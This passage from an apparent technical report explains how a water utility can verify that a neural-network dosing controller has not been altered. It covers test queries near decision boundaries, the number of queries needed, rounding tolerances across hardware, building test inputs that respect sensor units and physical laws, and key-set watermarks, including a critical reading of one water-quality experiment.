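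Experiments by Bai and colleagues support this. They made ten altered copies for each of six kinds of alteration. One of the hardest kinds to catch changed the answer to a single chosen image. On CIFAR-10, one query caught it 35.7 per cent of the time with two tied categories and 65.2 per cent with ten. With five queries and enough tied categories, the method caught every alteration in the tests, while sensitive samples and *PublicCheck* sometimes missed the subtle ones. Its queries were also quicker to make, taking 0.21 seconds each for ResNet-18 with small images, against 0.71 for *PublicCheck* and 1.48 for a sensitive sample.

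*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea for label-only access. Its method places queries near steep boundaries, where the scores change quickly and the answers react strongly to an altered network, and spreads them over different parts of the boundary. This combines the strong reaction that He and colleagues looked for with the near-tie that label-only access requires. The team reports that the method is more sensitive and faster than the earlier label-only methods.

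Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, also even out the probabilities, but they need only the probabilities that the model returns. They started from the observation that networks repeatedly learn and forget certain training images and give unusually even probabilities for them. Their queries detected changes of about 0.0001 in the weights. Despite the word "watermarking" in the title, the method does not change the network, unlike watermarks that train the network to answer a key set.

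This would suit a network that sorts incoming water into one of ten types, as K-water's software does, but it is not directly useful for the dosing network, which has no output categories.

### How many queries are enough

Suppose that each query misses an alteration with probability q, independently of the others. Then n queries all miss it with probability q to the power n. To catch 95 per cent of alterations, the checker needs

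n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln q

The *PublicCheck* comparison gives the miss rate for two queries, so q is the square root of that rate. For sensitive samples the rate was 15.6 per cent, so q = √0.156 = 0.395 and n = 3.2, which rounds up to four queries.

| Type of query | Missed by two queries | Missed by one, if independent | Queries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PublicCheck* | 2% | 14% | 2 |
| Sensitive samples | 15.6% | 39.5% | 4 |
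| Ordinary images | More than 90% | About 95% or more | At least 57 |

The assumption that queries are independent is wrong in several ways, and the errors do not all go in the same direction. One *PublicCheck* query caught 57 per cent of the compressed models, not the 86 per cent that the table implies. If the queries were independent, two would catch 82 per cent, but two caught 98 per cent. Well-chosen queries complement each other because each tests a different part of the boundary. Similarly, three sensitive samples were enough in tests by He and colleagues, with a miss rate of 4.72 per cent.

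With ordinary images drawn at random, the miss rate follows the formula closely. In the test where stop signs could be misread as anything, 83 ordinary images cut the miss rate to 1 per cent, 166 cut it to 0.01 per cent and 332 cut it to one in 100 million. Over the same range, the number of selected sensitive samples needed rose only from two to four.

Assuming that queries are independent can overstate the detection rate when some alterations are much harder to catch than others. Suppose one query catches 90 per cent of the easy alterations and 10 per cent of the hard ones, and each kind makes up half the total. One query then catches 50 per cent on average, and the formula predicts that five will catch 97 per cent. The five queries actually catch nearly all the easy alterations but only 41 per cent of the hard ones, or about 70 per cent overall. Sending more queries may not help at all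 against a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. Repeating the same query does not help either, unless the model has changed in between.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) provides broader figures. The researchers combined three image networks with three image datasets, made 30 altered copies of each combination, and measured how often a query's label changed. The last column shows the formula's results for the study's averages.

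| Type of query | Label changed | Queries needed for 95%, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 41 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 22 |
| *PublicCheck* | 29.4% | 9 |
| *SDBF* | 49.4% | 5 |

The order is the same as before, but the advantage over ordinary images is much smaller, especially for sensitive samples. These averages mix easy and hard alterations, so the true numbers are probably higher. The "fewer than ten queries" result comes from particular networks and attacks, so a utility should test its own queries on altered copies of its own model.

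The same paper proves that the more a query's sensitivity exceeds that of ordinary data, the easier the query is to distinguish from that data. This is the main limit of these methods. It matters little if the utility is looking for accidents or forgotten updates, but a utility that does not trust its supplier should not rely on a few highly sensitive queries alone.

Most of the research assumes a customer who pays for every query, but ordinary queries cost a plant very little because the dosing network already processes one real reading a minute. The utility can run the same readings through the reference model and compare the doses, making 1,440 comparisons a day. These comparisons are far from independent, so the checker may learn little more from a dry week than from a few queries. Adding stored readings from storms, cold spells and algae blooms would help more than another dry week.

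### Setting a tolerance for rounding

A comparison of doses also needs a rule for small differences, because two computers can run the same weights on the same input and get slightly different answers. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add the parts in different orders.

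A model's outputs can depend on the processor and software used to run it. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites earlier work in which the instructions a processor used, or the method a graphics processor used for a calculation, changed the outputs between platforms and sometimes on the same platform. The number of inputs a language model handled at once also affected its answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models that ran on every platform in its tests. One operation gave identical results in 10,000 runs on NVIDIA hardware but three different results on AMD hardware.

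Storing weights in 8 bits does not fully solve the problem, even though whole-number arithmetic is exact. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on a neural network for compressing video, traces differences to the steps that convert inputs to whole numbers and outputs back. For example, some software rounds 2.5 up to 3, while other software rounds it to 2, the nearest even number.

These differences can cause false alarms in label-only checks. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out that rounding is harmless when the leading category is far ahead but can change the answer when the margin is small. Queries chosen to lie near a boundary have small margins, so the guarantee of no false alarms holds only if the host's computer rounds in the same way as the one that produced the reference answers. A checker can run each candidate query on every type of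 hardware the host may use and discard any query whose label changes.

The simplest solution is to use the same hardware as the supplier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran a language model ten times on each of seven graphics processors and found no differences between runs on the same type of processor. Different cards built on the same architecture, such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200, also produced identical outputs. If the supplier discloses its processor and software versions, the utility can rent the same type of processor and require identical outputs.

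Otherwise, the utility needs a tolerance, and *TAO* (2025) combines two ways of finding one. It derives a theoretical limit for each part of the network from the relative error of each operation, which is at most about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers and 0.0005 for 16-bit ones. It does not combine these limits across a whole deep network, because that would be impractical. It also measures the error empirically, by running representative inputs on several devices and recording how much the results differ.

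A rough estimate of the rounding error is still possible for the small dosing network. Its longest path involves sums of 9, 64 and 64 terms, or 137 in all. If large positive and negative terms do not nearly cancel, the worst relative error is about 137 × u. At a dose of 37 milligrams per litre, that is an error of 0.0003 milligrams per litre in 32-bit arithmetic but 2.5 in 16-bit arithmetic. Errors partly offset each other in practice, so the typical 16-bit error would be nearer 0.2. A utility that wants a strict check should therefore ask for 32-bit calculation.

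Engineers should base the final tolerance on measured differences. They could run the approved network on every permitted combination of hardware and software, using the test queries and 500 stored readings. If the largest difference were 0.0004 milligrams per litre, a tolerance of 0.002 would leave room for untested combinations of inputs and still be a thousandth of the change in output that the plant allows from an update, which is 2 milligrams per litre. In the simplified network, a test with this tolerance would detect a drop in w from 40 to 39.99 at the highest turbidity. If outputs vary more between machines for some queries than for others, each query should have its own tolerance, because a single tolerance loose enough for all of them would make the most stable queries less sensitive to alterations.

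If the tolerance is set at the 99.9th percentile of the measured differences, about one in a thousand answers from an unaltered model will fall outside it. With ten queries a day, and again assuming independence, the utility would get a false alarm on about 1 per cent of days, or three to four times a year. Setting the tolerance above the largest measured difference, with some margin, avoids most of these.

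Before relying on the tolerance, engineers should also test it on deliberately altered copies of the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* divides the difference caused by a changed setting by the normal difference between machines. The same ratio works for altered weights. If machines normally differ by 0.0004 milligrams per litre, an alteration that moves a dose by 0.04 has a ratio of 100, and the check will easily detect it. An alteration that moves the dose by only 0.0005 has a ratio close to 1, and the checker cannot tell it from a change of processor.

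## Making test inputs from mixed sensor data

Researchers developed nearly all of these query methods on photographs. A program that makes test images can set each pixel to any value from 0 to 255 and still produce an image. If it sets the values in a row of plant readings just as freely, the row may describe water unlike that in any river, or a pipe with more flowing out than in.

Making test queries physically realistic is worth the effort mainly when a gateway or a dishonest host might screen them. In many plants, as *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes, a gateway removes measurements that break physical rules, so an impossible query would never reach the model. A dishonest host could also recognise such a query and answer it from a stored copy of the approved model. If the plant runs the network itself and sends queries straight to it, neither problem arises, and an impossible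 row of readings can still reveal a failing memory chip.

### Units decide which weights a query tests

Suppose a controller computes a command from a pressure p and a temperature T:

command = w₁ × p + w₂ × T + b

When w₁ changes, the command changes at the rate p. The rates for w₂ and b are T and 1. The sensitivity of a query is the sum of the squared rates, or p² + T² + 1, which is the squared size of the input plus 1. With ordinary air pressure in pascals and a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius, the two readings contribute in the ratio

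101,325² / 20² ≈ 26 million to one

A search for the most sensitive input would therefore raise the pressure and almost ignore the temperature. If an engineer records that pressure in bar, as 1.01325, the temperature outweighs it by about 390 to one, even though the air has not changed.

The formula goes wrong because it is valid only if an alteration changes every weight by a similar amount. When pressure is measured in pascals, w₁ has to be tiny, so a change of 0.01 would be enormous for w₁ but might be trivial for w₂.

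Larger networks have the same problem in their first layer. The rate for a weight from a sensor to a hidden unit is the sensor's reading multiplied by a factor that depends only on the unit. Each sensor's share of the first layer's sensitivity is therefore proportional to its squared reading, as in the two-sensor controller.

Normalisation removes the units, but the method used determines which weights a query tests. Hoque and colleagues mention two common methods, the min–max rule and standardisation. Standardisation subtracts a sensor's average from each reading and divides the result by the sensor's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The table shows turbidity normalised both ways, assuming an average of 3.96 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

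| Turbidity | Min–max value | Squared | Standardised value | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 (clearest) | 0 | 0 | −3.1 | 9.8 |
| 3.96 (average) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.74 (muddiest) | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 12.1 |

Under the min–max rule, the clearest water gives a turbidity input of zero, so a query with that reading tests none of the 64 weights that lead out of that input. Under standardisation, the average reading becomes zero instead. A row in which all nine readings are average therefore tests none of the 576 weights that lead out of the sensor inputs.

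One fix is to multiply each rate by the size of its weight before squaring. The total then measures the effect of changing every weight by the same percentage. Switching from pascals to bar does not change it, because w₁ grows as p shrinks. This takes almost no extra computing, but weights that are zero add nothing to the total, even though somebody could alter the model by making one of them large. It is safer to make half the queries with each formula and to check that, for every sensor, at least one query has a scaled reading well away from zero.

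### Ranges that nobody fixed in advance

The search that He and colleagues use to find sensitive samples needs limits for every input. For a sensor, these could be, for example, the range the instrument can report, the range in the training data or the range in normal operation. The public water dataset has pH values from 0 to 14. A search with those limits could easily produce a test input with a pH of 14, which would mean water as caustic as drain cleaner.

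The training data can also contain errors. Suppose somebody once typed a turbidity of 674 instead of 6.74, and the min–max rule took that as the maximum. Ordinary readings, from 1.45 to 6.74, would then scale to values from 0 to 0.008. A search in steps of 0.01 would jump over all of them, and more than 99 per cent of the supposedly permitted range would be turbidity levels that the plant has never had.

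The plant cannot simply correct the maximum, because the network learned its weights with the wrong one. It can leave the approved constants alone and give the search separate limits, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles of the plant's own readings. These limits make the test somewhat less sensitive. In the simplified dosing network, if the search stopped at a scaled turbidity of 0.8, the drop in w from 40 to 38 would change the dose by 1.6 milligrams per litre instead of 2.

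Limits on each sensor are still not enough, because a realistic row needs all its readings to be plausible at once. Suppose that each of nine sensors normally uses a fifth of its scaled range. If a program draws every value at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the chance that all nine look normal is

(1/5)⁹ = 1 / 1,953,125

or about once in two million tries. In their 2023 experiment on water and grid data, Hoque and colleagues also generated random inputs between 0 and 1, and they describe the results as indistinguishable from ordinary data. A check of each sensor's range would indeed pass them, but a check against each sensor's usual values could reject most of them. They drew from a bell-shaped distribution, which can improve the odds. If each curve were centred on the sensor's normal band and about two-thirds of its draws fell inside, all nine readings would look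 normal about once in 30 tries. Even those rows would ignore how the readings depend on one another.

It is better to start from a real row and change it slightly, as He and colleagues do with images. They found it generally better to limit the change relative to the size of the original input, but that rule needs adjusting for sensor data. With standardised readings, a perfectly average row has size zero, so the rule would permit no change. A limit based on each sensor's normal band avoids this. For example, the search might move each reading by at most a tenth of the width of its band.

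### Readings that obey physical laws

Suppose pipes A and B join to form pipe C, and each pipe has a flow meter. Water is neither lost nor added, so the readings satisfy

a + b − c = 0

The coefficients of the readings are n = (1, 1, −1). If a real row obeys the law, a changed version of that row obeys it only if the changes do too. Li, Yang and colleagues prove this for any set of linear equations.

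A search that follows the sensitivity alone may propose the change (1, 1, −1), which raises a and b by 1 and lowers c by 1. The sum is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 instead of 0. To find the permitted part of a proposed change d, the program subtracts the part that breaks the law:

permitted part = d − (n · d / n · n) × n

For d = (1, 1, −1), n · d and n · n are both 3, so the program subtracts the whole change and nothing is left. For d = (1, 0, 0), which raises only a, the result is

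(1, 0, 0) − (1/3) × (1, 1, −1) = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3)

The query now raises a by two-thirds, lowers b by one-third and raises c by one-third. The length of this change is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 0.82, or 82 per cent of the original.

The law has to be in the same units as the search. If meters A and B range from 0 to 100 cubic metres an hour and meter C from 0 to 200, the law for the scaled readings becomes a + b − 2c = 0. The permitted part of (1, 0, 0) is then (5/6, −1/6, 1/3). A program that applied the original law to scaled readings would produce rows that satisfy it as scaled values but break it when converted back to cubic metres an hour.

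Grid operators already run a test of this kind on their measurements. Li, Yang and colleagues give the standard model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and x is the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each junction. H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and lines, and e is the measurement error. The operator's software finds the state that best fits the readings, calculates what the meters should show in that state, and subtracts this from the actual readings. If the difference, called the residual, is too large, the software treats some of the data as bad.

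In the pipe example, the state is the flows in A and B. If the true readings are (10, 20, 30), the residual is zero. Raising the first reading to 11 gives a residual of (1/3, 1/3, −1/3), with a length of 0.58. Changing the true readings by (1, 1, −1) gives a residual of length 1.73, the full length of the change. The corrected change gives a residual of zero. The residual is the forbidden part that the correction subtracts, so a grid operator can use its existing bad-data test to screen test queries.

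In a large system, the correction may remove only a little of the change made to the readings. Li, Yang and colleagues use a standard test grid with 39 junctions and 46 lines, with one reading for each line. In the simplified model, 38 voltage angles, measured relative to the remaining junction, determine all 46 flows, so the flows must obey eight independent laws. A change in a random direction keeps on average 38/46 of its squared length, or about 91 per cent of its length. But the most sensitive direction is not random, and the correction could remove most of a change in that direction.

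Some laws are inequalities. If pipe C has another outlet before its meter, c can be smaller than a + b but not larger. Readings from real meters also differ slightly from the true flow, so the operator's tests allow a small mismatch. A query in which c equals a + b to the last decimal place could stand out for being too exact. The program should add errors typical of each meter before it computes the expected answer.

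Enforcing laws and ranges together is harder, because moving one reading back to its limit can break a law that the row had satisfied. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) solve this for linear inequalities, which can also express ranges and equations. Their program processes the readings in an order the user chooses. For each reading, it computes the lowest and highest values that leave a valid choice for the later ones, and moves the reading to the nearer limit if it lies outside. For example, if the order is a, b, c and meter C reads no higher than 200, the program keeps b at or below 200 − a and then sets c to a + b.

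Five programs that generate artificial tables of data were tested on six datasets. In more than half of the 30 combinations, most rows broke at least one known rule. On one medical dataset, four of the five programs broke rules in more than 95 per cent of rows, for instance by giving a patient a maximum haemoglobin level below the minimum. The correction reduced violations to zero in every combination, and in all but one it added at most 0.03 seconds per thousand rows.

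Learning the rules from data is less reliable. Li, Yang and colleagues tested another team's autoencoder, which had been trained on normal measurements to make altered rows physically plausible, and found that its output could still break physical laws. *PublicCheck* uses an autoencoder to keep its test images natural, so on sensor data it would probably also need an explicit correction. Such corrections can weaken a query. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that methods that ignore such rules when changing inputs become much less effective once the rules are enforced. That paper studies attempts to mislead a model, but sensitive samples rely on a similar freedom to change the input.

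Test inputs that obey the laws can also miss some alterations. Suppose a controller multiplies the three flows by the weights (2, 2, 0) and adds the results, and somebody changes the weights to (3, 3, −1). For the readings (10, 20, 30), the original gives 20 + 40 = 60 and the altered version gives 30 + 60 − 30 = 60. The two versions agree whenever c = a + b, so no test input that obeys this law can reveal the change. If meter C fails and reads zero, the original still gives 60, but the altered version gives 90.

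The plant should therefore include a few queries that imitate sensor faults. It has to insert them after the bad-data test, which would otherwise remove them. A suspicious host will notice these queries more easily than the others, but meters do fail, so an occasional faulty row does not prove that the controller is being tested.

Many sensor readings are related only approximately. For example, the ratio of dissolved solids to conductivity varies with the minerals in the water. Engineers can estimate the ratio's normal range from the plant's own records, rather than from the public water dataset, and reject queries whose ratio falls outside it.

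### Sequences and rare operating modes

A recurrent network updates a set of stored numbers, its memory, with each new reading, so its output depends on earlier readings as well as the latest one. A checker who sends only a single row of sensor data tests only part of the network.

Suppose a dosing network updates one memory value, m, every minute:

new m = r × old m + 0.1 × scaled turbidity

dose = 10 + 40 × new m

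The approved value of r is 0.9, and somebody changes it to 0.88. The table shows the dose if the memory starts at zero and the scaled turbidity stays at 1.

| Readings sent | Approved dose | Altered dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 25.7 |
| 30 | 48.3 | 42.6 |

The first output doesn't depend on r, because r multiplies a memory that is still empty. After half an hour of readings, the difference is 5.7 milligrams per litre.

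The checker also has to control what is in the memory at the start. This is easy if the host can reset the memory. Otherwise the sequence has to be long enough for the old contents to fade. At r = 0.9, it takes 66 readings for the old contents' effect to fall below a thousandth of its original size. If the service accepts one reading a minute, a single query then takes more than an hour.

A test sequence can also disturb the live controller by filling its memory with made-up weather data. The software should save the memory before the test and restore it afterwards. During the test, a fallback controller or a fixed setting should run the pump. Testing a second copy of the network is less disruptive, but it doesn't check the weights that the live controller is using.

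Physical laws also link the steps of a sequence. If a query raises the level of a tank with a surface area of 100 square metres by 10 centimetres within a minute, 10 cubic metres of water must have entered, so the flow meters must show an extra inflow of 600 cubic metres an hour. The simplest way to respect these links is to alter a whole stretch of real readings slightly. The program can include the links between steps as further equations and correct the changes to the whole sequence at once. With nine sensors and 66 steps, it then corrects 594 numbers instead of nine.

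*Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan, 2019) describes a way to mark controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The method hides an identifier as an unlikely sequence of steps that only a controller trained to follow it will complete. It is meant to detect stolen copies, but an integrity check on such a controller would also need sequences of inputs.

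Rare operating modes cause a different kind of gap, because a query cannot test the weights that lead out of inactive units. In a plant, some units may become active only during start-up, after a filter has been cleaned or in a severe storm. Suppose one unit adds

100 × max(0, scaled turbidity − 0.9)

to the dose. If somebody changes the 100 to zero, every query with a scaled turbidity of 0.9 or less gives the approved answer. At the muddiest setting, the dose is 10 milligrams per litre too low.

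Queries chosen from a random sample of the plant's history can miss rare operating modes, even when the sample is large. If start-up takes two hours and happens twice a year, it fills about one row in 2,200, and a pool of 100 rows will usually contain none. Engineers should list the modes and choose some queries from each, which requires a larger test set and time to label the records. For a mode that the plant has never recorded, they may need a simulator and an expert to judge whether its output is believable.

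The laws can change with the mode. When an operator opens a bypass, c may no longer equal a + b. A pump may be off, with no flow, or on, with a flow between 80 and 100. Linear inequalities cannot express this choice, because they also permit every average of two permitted rows. For example, averaging "off, 0" and "on, 90" gives a half-on pump with a flow of 45. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) deals with such either/or rules, and reports that in six of 25 cases, ordinary generators broke them in more than half of their rows. For a test set, it may be simpler to search each mode separately, using its own laws and ranges.

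### Categories, gaps and slow sensors

A search that takes small steps cannot handle a valve that is either open or closed, because it will produce values such as 0.37 open. Rounding this to "closed" may remove the sensitivity that the search found. The program should fix the valve positions first, then adjust only the continuous readings.

The program then has to repeat the search for different combinations of valve and pump settings. Three two-position valves and a pump with four settings have 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. At the 3.2 seconds that He and colleagues needed for each image query, searching all 32 would take under two minutes. Twenty such valves have more than a million combinations, which would take 39 days. Most of these never occur in practice, so the program should use only combinations from the plant's records.

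Missing readings also need a rule. When a sensor drops out, some software repeats its last value, some inserts an average and some writes a code such as −999. With the usual turbidity constants, the min–max rule turns −999 into −189, whose square is nearly 36,000 times that of the muddiest normal reading when scaled the same way. A search that is allowed to use this value will therefore always choose it.

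Engineers should treat "missing" as a category, like the position of a valve. For each test row, they choose which sensor is missing, let the plant's own software fill the gap, and adjust only the other values. Covering nine sensors takes nine such rows for single failures and 36 more for every pair. The rows should enter before the software fills the gaps, so that they can also reveal a change in the filling rule, which can alter the dose as much as a change in the weights.

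Sensors may also report at different rates. A turbidity meter may give a reading every minute, while a laboratory measures organic carbon once a day. The plant's software then repeats the carbon value in 1,440 rows. A search that adjusts each row separately would make the daily measurement vary from minute to minute. The program has to treat the repeated values as one number, add up their effects on the sensitivity and change them all together. This takes little computation, but it leaves the search fewer numbers to adjust. With eight sensors that report every minute and one daily measurement, a day of readings has 11,521 adjustable numbers instead of 12,960.

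Instruments report a limited number of digits, so a query with a turbidity of 4.1837264 would look odd if the meter shows two decimal places. The program should round each reading as the instrument does and then recompute the reference model's answer, because rounding can move a query back across a decision boundary.

### Evidence from models that do not read images

The best evidence on query-based checks outside images comes from graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. A power grid is such a graph, with junctions as items and lines as links, but the tests used papers and blogs. In *Securing Graph Neural Networks in MLaaS*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer networks to classify the items in four collections. In one experiment, they flipped the highest exponent bit of a randomly chosen weight and counted only flips that lowered accuracy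 by more than 5 per cent. They compared ordinary queries, sensitive samples and their own method, which changes the links in a query as well as the attributes of its items. The table shows how often a single query exposed the flip when the checker had the original model.

| Collection | Ordinary query | Sensitive sample | Query with changed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 3.1% | 11.8% | 66.7% |
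| Citeseer (papers) | 4.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% |
| Pubmed (papers) | 53.6% | 19.9% | 88.5% |
| Polblogs (blogs) | 46.0% | Not possible | 80.0% |

On two of the collections, sensitive samples did worse than ordinary queries. The method changes only an item's attributes, such as a paper's keywords, but the network's answer also depends heavily on the links between items. The blogs have no attributes, so the method could not produce a query for them.

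The results for other alterations were mixed. When Wu and colleagues altered the last layer's offsets in the Cora network, a sensitive sample caught 56.7 per cent of the changes and their own method caught 38.2 per cent. Both methods caught every replacement of a network with one trained on a maliciously altered graph, on all three collections of papers. Plant operators therefore cannot assume that the method that does best on average will do best for every alteration.

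Choosing queries to activate as many units as possible also helped less than it does with images. A few queries activated more than 85 per cent of the units in these small networks, and after that, good and poor queries differed little by this measure. The dosing network is small too, so its checker should probably compare queries by how well they expose altered copies.

Wu and colleagues also made their queries harder to predict by drawing random candidates and then picking the best of them. If a host marks m of the N items as likely queries, the chance that its list includes all k real ones is about (m/N)^k. A host that marked a tenth of the items would anticipate all five queries about once in 100,000 attempts. The same method would work with random rows from a plant's records, but the queries would be slightly less sensitive.

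In *DeepiSign-G*, Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) hid a fragile watermark in the weights of a recurrent network that judges whether film reviews are positive. The network's accuracy stayed at 84.47 per cent. They then retrained the network to call a negative review positive whenever the review contained a certain harmless sentence. After one batch of retraining, 28.24 per cent of the hidden bits were wrong. When the backdoor was complete, 49.58 per cent were wrong, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews had fallen by only one point. The check reads the weights and needs no test inputs, so it avoids the difficulties with units and physical laws. However, a utility that can only send queries cannot use it, and the evidence for recurrent networks comes from one network that reads text.

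In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise six human activities from 561 values computed from a smartphone's motion sensors, and to give secret answers to 50 random inputs. A conventional network gave all 50 answers correctly and still did so after further training, so this check would have missed the retraining. They also put a different type of classifier on a chip and disturbed it with low voltage and a fast clock. Its accuracy fell from 93.5 to 87.5 per cent, and it gave 33 of the 50 secret answers. That passes their ownership test, which requires 18, but a check requiring all 50 would have detected the fault.

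The random inputs look nothing like motion data, which is fine for a test of ownership. Even if each of the 561 values normally covered 90% of its possible range, an input drawn uniformly at random would have every value within its normal range only about twice in 10²⁶ tries.

Most related work on controllers and energy data has other aims. *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (2026) notes that watermarks for learned control policies mainly serve to prove ownership. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025), for example, reads such a mark from a distance by observing how a robot moves. *Deep-Learning-based Frequency-Domain Watermarking for Energy System Time Series Data Asset Protection* (2025) marks energy data, and *MUSE* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) marks artificially generated tables. Neither mark would reveal a change to a controller.

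Only one published study, the 2023 experiment on water and grid data, appears to have tested a query-based integrity check on networks that read plant measurements. Those networks were classifiers, and no published study appears to have tested such a check on a network that outputs a command. The repairs for units, laws and modes follow from mathematics and from work on related problems, so plant operators who adopt them have to measure how well they work.

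### Building the test set

The order of the steps matters, because a later correction can undo an earlier one.

1. Decide where the queries enter the system and who might recognise them. Queries that enter as raw readings also test the conversion formulas and normalisation constants.
2. For every input, write down its unit, resolution, sampling interval and normal range in each operating mode, and how the software fills a gap. List the physical laws that connect the inputs, with the mismatch that real meters show.
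3. Draw real rows at random from the plant's records for each mode, after removing known sensor faults. For a recurrent network, draw whole sequences.
4. Fix the categories and missing readings in each row.
5. Adjust the remaining readings to raise the sensitivity, using both the plain formula and the one that multiplies each rate by its weight. Include the weights of all layers.
6. After every adjustment, restore the laws, ranges and permitted rates of change together.
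7. Convert the result to the original units, add typical meter errors and round to each instrument's resolution. Check that the row still passes the plant's bad-data test.
8. Compute the reference model's answers to the finished rows and set a tolerance for each.
9. Make altered copies of the model. Change weights in every layer, the weights leading out of each sensor, individual normalisation constants and units that are active only in rare modes. Keep the queries that together expose the most copies, and make new ones for any copy that escapes.
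10. Add some unmodified readings and a few imitation sensor faults. Run the whole set on unaltered copies, on all permitted hardware, to look for false alarms.
11. Store the set where neither the host nor the controller can read it, and build a new one after each authorised update.

The test set for the dosing network would contain 36 queries: four for each of six modes, nine rows with one missing sensor each, and three imitation faults. A network that takes single rows could process them in seconds. A recurrent network that needs 66 readings per query and accepts one reading a minute would take about 40 hours, so the utility would have to spread the test over several nights or negotiate a faster test connection with the supplier.

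## Embedding a secret response in the model

Engineers can alter a network before they approve it so that it gives planned answers to a secret set of inputs. This is one kind of watermark, and the secret inputs and their expected answers form its key set. With sensitive samples and similar test queries, the checker instead leaves the network as it is and looks for inputs whose outputs happen to change when the network is altered. Watermarks for neural networks began as a way to prove who owns a stolen model. In a 2023 experiment on water and grid data, Hoque and colleagues adapted one to check the integrity of models in cyber-physical systems.

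### Planting the keys

The engineers first train the network as usual, for example to judge from nine readings whether water is fit to drink. They then generate random rows of nine scaled values, give each row a random label, and train the network again on the real and random rows together. Most networks have more weights than their task needs, so they can also memorise some random rows. The engineers keep the random rows that the network labelled wrongly before the second training and correctly after it. Later, a checker sends these rows to the deployed network and counts how many answers match the rows' labels.

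Four invented rows show how the selection works:

| Row | Random label | Answer before | Answer after | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fit | Unfit | Fit | Yes |
| B | Fit | Fit | Fit | No, the network gave this answer anyway |
| C | Unfit | Fit | Fit | No, the network did not learn it |
| D | Unfit | Fit | Unfit | Yes |

The printed formulas for this selection are inconsistent. One selects the rows that were wrong before (A, C and D), and another selects those that were right after (A, B and D). The last formula should select the rows in both groups (A and D), but as printed it selects the rows for which the network gave the same answer before and after (B and C).

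Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*, state the same rule clearly for image classifiers. They start with 20 times as many random candidates as the keys they need. During the second training, they also reduce each weight adjustment to a tenth of its usual size to protect the network's accuracy. Hoque and colleagues also multiply the number of keys by a constant but do not give its value. If it were 20, 100 keys would need 2,000 random rows, compared with only 3,276 real ones.

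The scheme works only for classifiers, so it does not suit the dosing network. Hoque and colleagues suggest replacing the last layer of networks that output a number. In the dosing network, the new layer could sort doses into bands, but this would make it a different controller that needs its own approval.

### What the water experiment found

Hoque and colleagues describe two tasks, judging water quality and detecting anomalies in meter readings from a standard test grid with 14 junctions, but publish results only for the first. The first three columns below show those results. The last column is a calculation, explained further down, of how often an unmarked network would pass the check if the pass mark were 90 per cent.

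| Keys | Accuracy on water | Match rate of an unmarked network | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.12% | 83.99% | 51% |
| 20 | 68.71% | 78.01% | 15% |
| 30 | 67.32% | 69.99% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 65.84% | 71.49% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 65.34% | 65.99% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 60 | 63.36% | 62.66% | 1 in 560,000 |
| 70 | 65.24%* | 63.01% | 1 in 3 million |
| 80 | 63.16%* | 64.24% | 1 in 7 million |
| 90 | 61.97% | 62.44% | 1 in 290 million |
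| 100 | 61.06% | 63.01% | 1 in 1.1 billion |

The two starred figures appear in the paper as 665.24 and 663.16 per cent. Removing the extra 6 from each gives values that fit the surrounding rows.

Adding more keys makes the marked network easier to tell from an unmarked one but less accurate at classifying water. A program that always answered "unfit" would be right 60.99 per cent of the time. With 100 keys, the network is more accurate than that program by 0.07 percentage points, or about two samples in 3,276.

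The network may still have learned a little. An ordinary network that Tabasum, Habib and colleagues (2026) trained on the same data for *AquaAugmentor* scored 61.02 per cent, yet it ranked a fit sample above an unfit one about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A plant would have little use for either network. Hoque and colleagues expect the training data to be more than 1,000 times as long as the key set in most cases. At that ratio, this dataset would allow only three keys. They don't report the network's accuracy without any keys, so the watermark's full effect on accuracy is unknown.

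The published match rates for unmarked networks, 62 to 84 per cent, seem too high for the method described. If the engineers keep only rows that the network got wrong before the second training, that earlier network should match none of the keys. Another unmarked network trained on the same data would probably agree with it on most rows and so match fewer than half. The printed formula would explain the rates better than the description does, because it keeps rows on which the networks from before and after the second training already agree. If the program followed the formula, a corrected version might separate marked networks from unmarked ones much better than the table suggests.

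Hoque and colleagues call the match rates for long key sets nearly random, but guessing between two labels would give 50 per cent, not 63. The rate also stops falling after about 60 keys, while accuracy mostly keeps falling.

Hoque and colleagues give no figures for several of their claims. They say that the check still works after the network has trained on newer data, but they do not report how many keys the marked network matches before or after such training. They describe the check's overhead as low, but do not report how long it takes. They also report no test on a network that somebody had altered and no result for the grid. The table therefore covers only the case where somebody replaces the marked network with a similar unmarked one. This fits their threat model, in which the attacker has similar data and nearly the same network structure.

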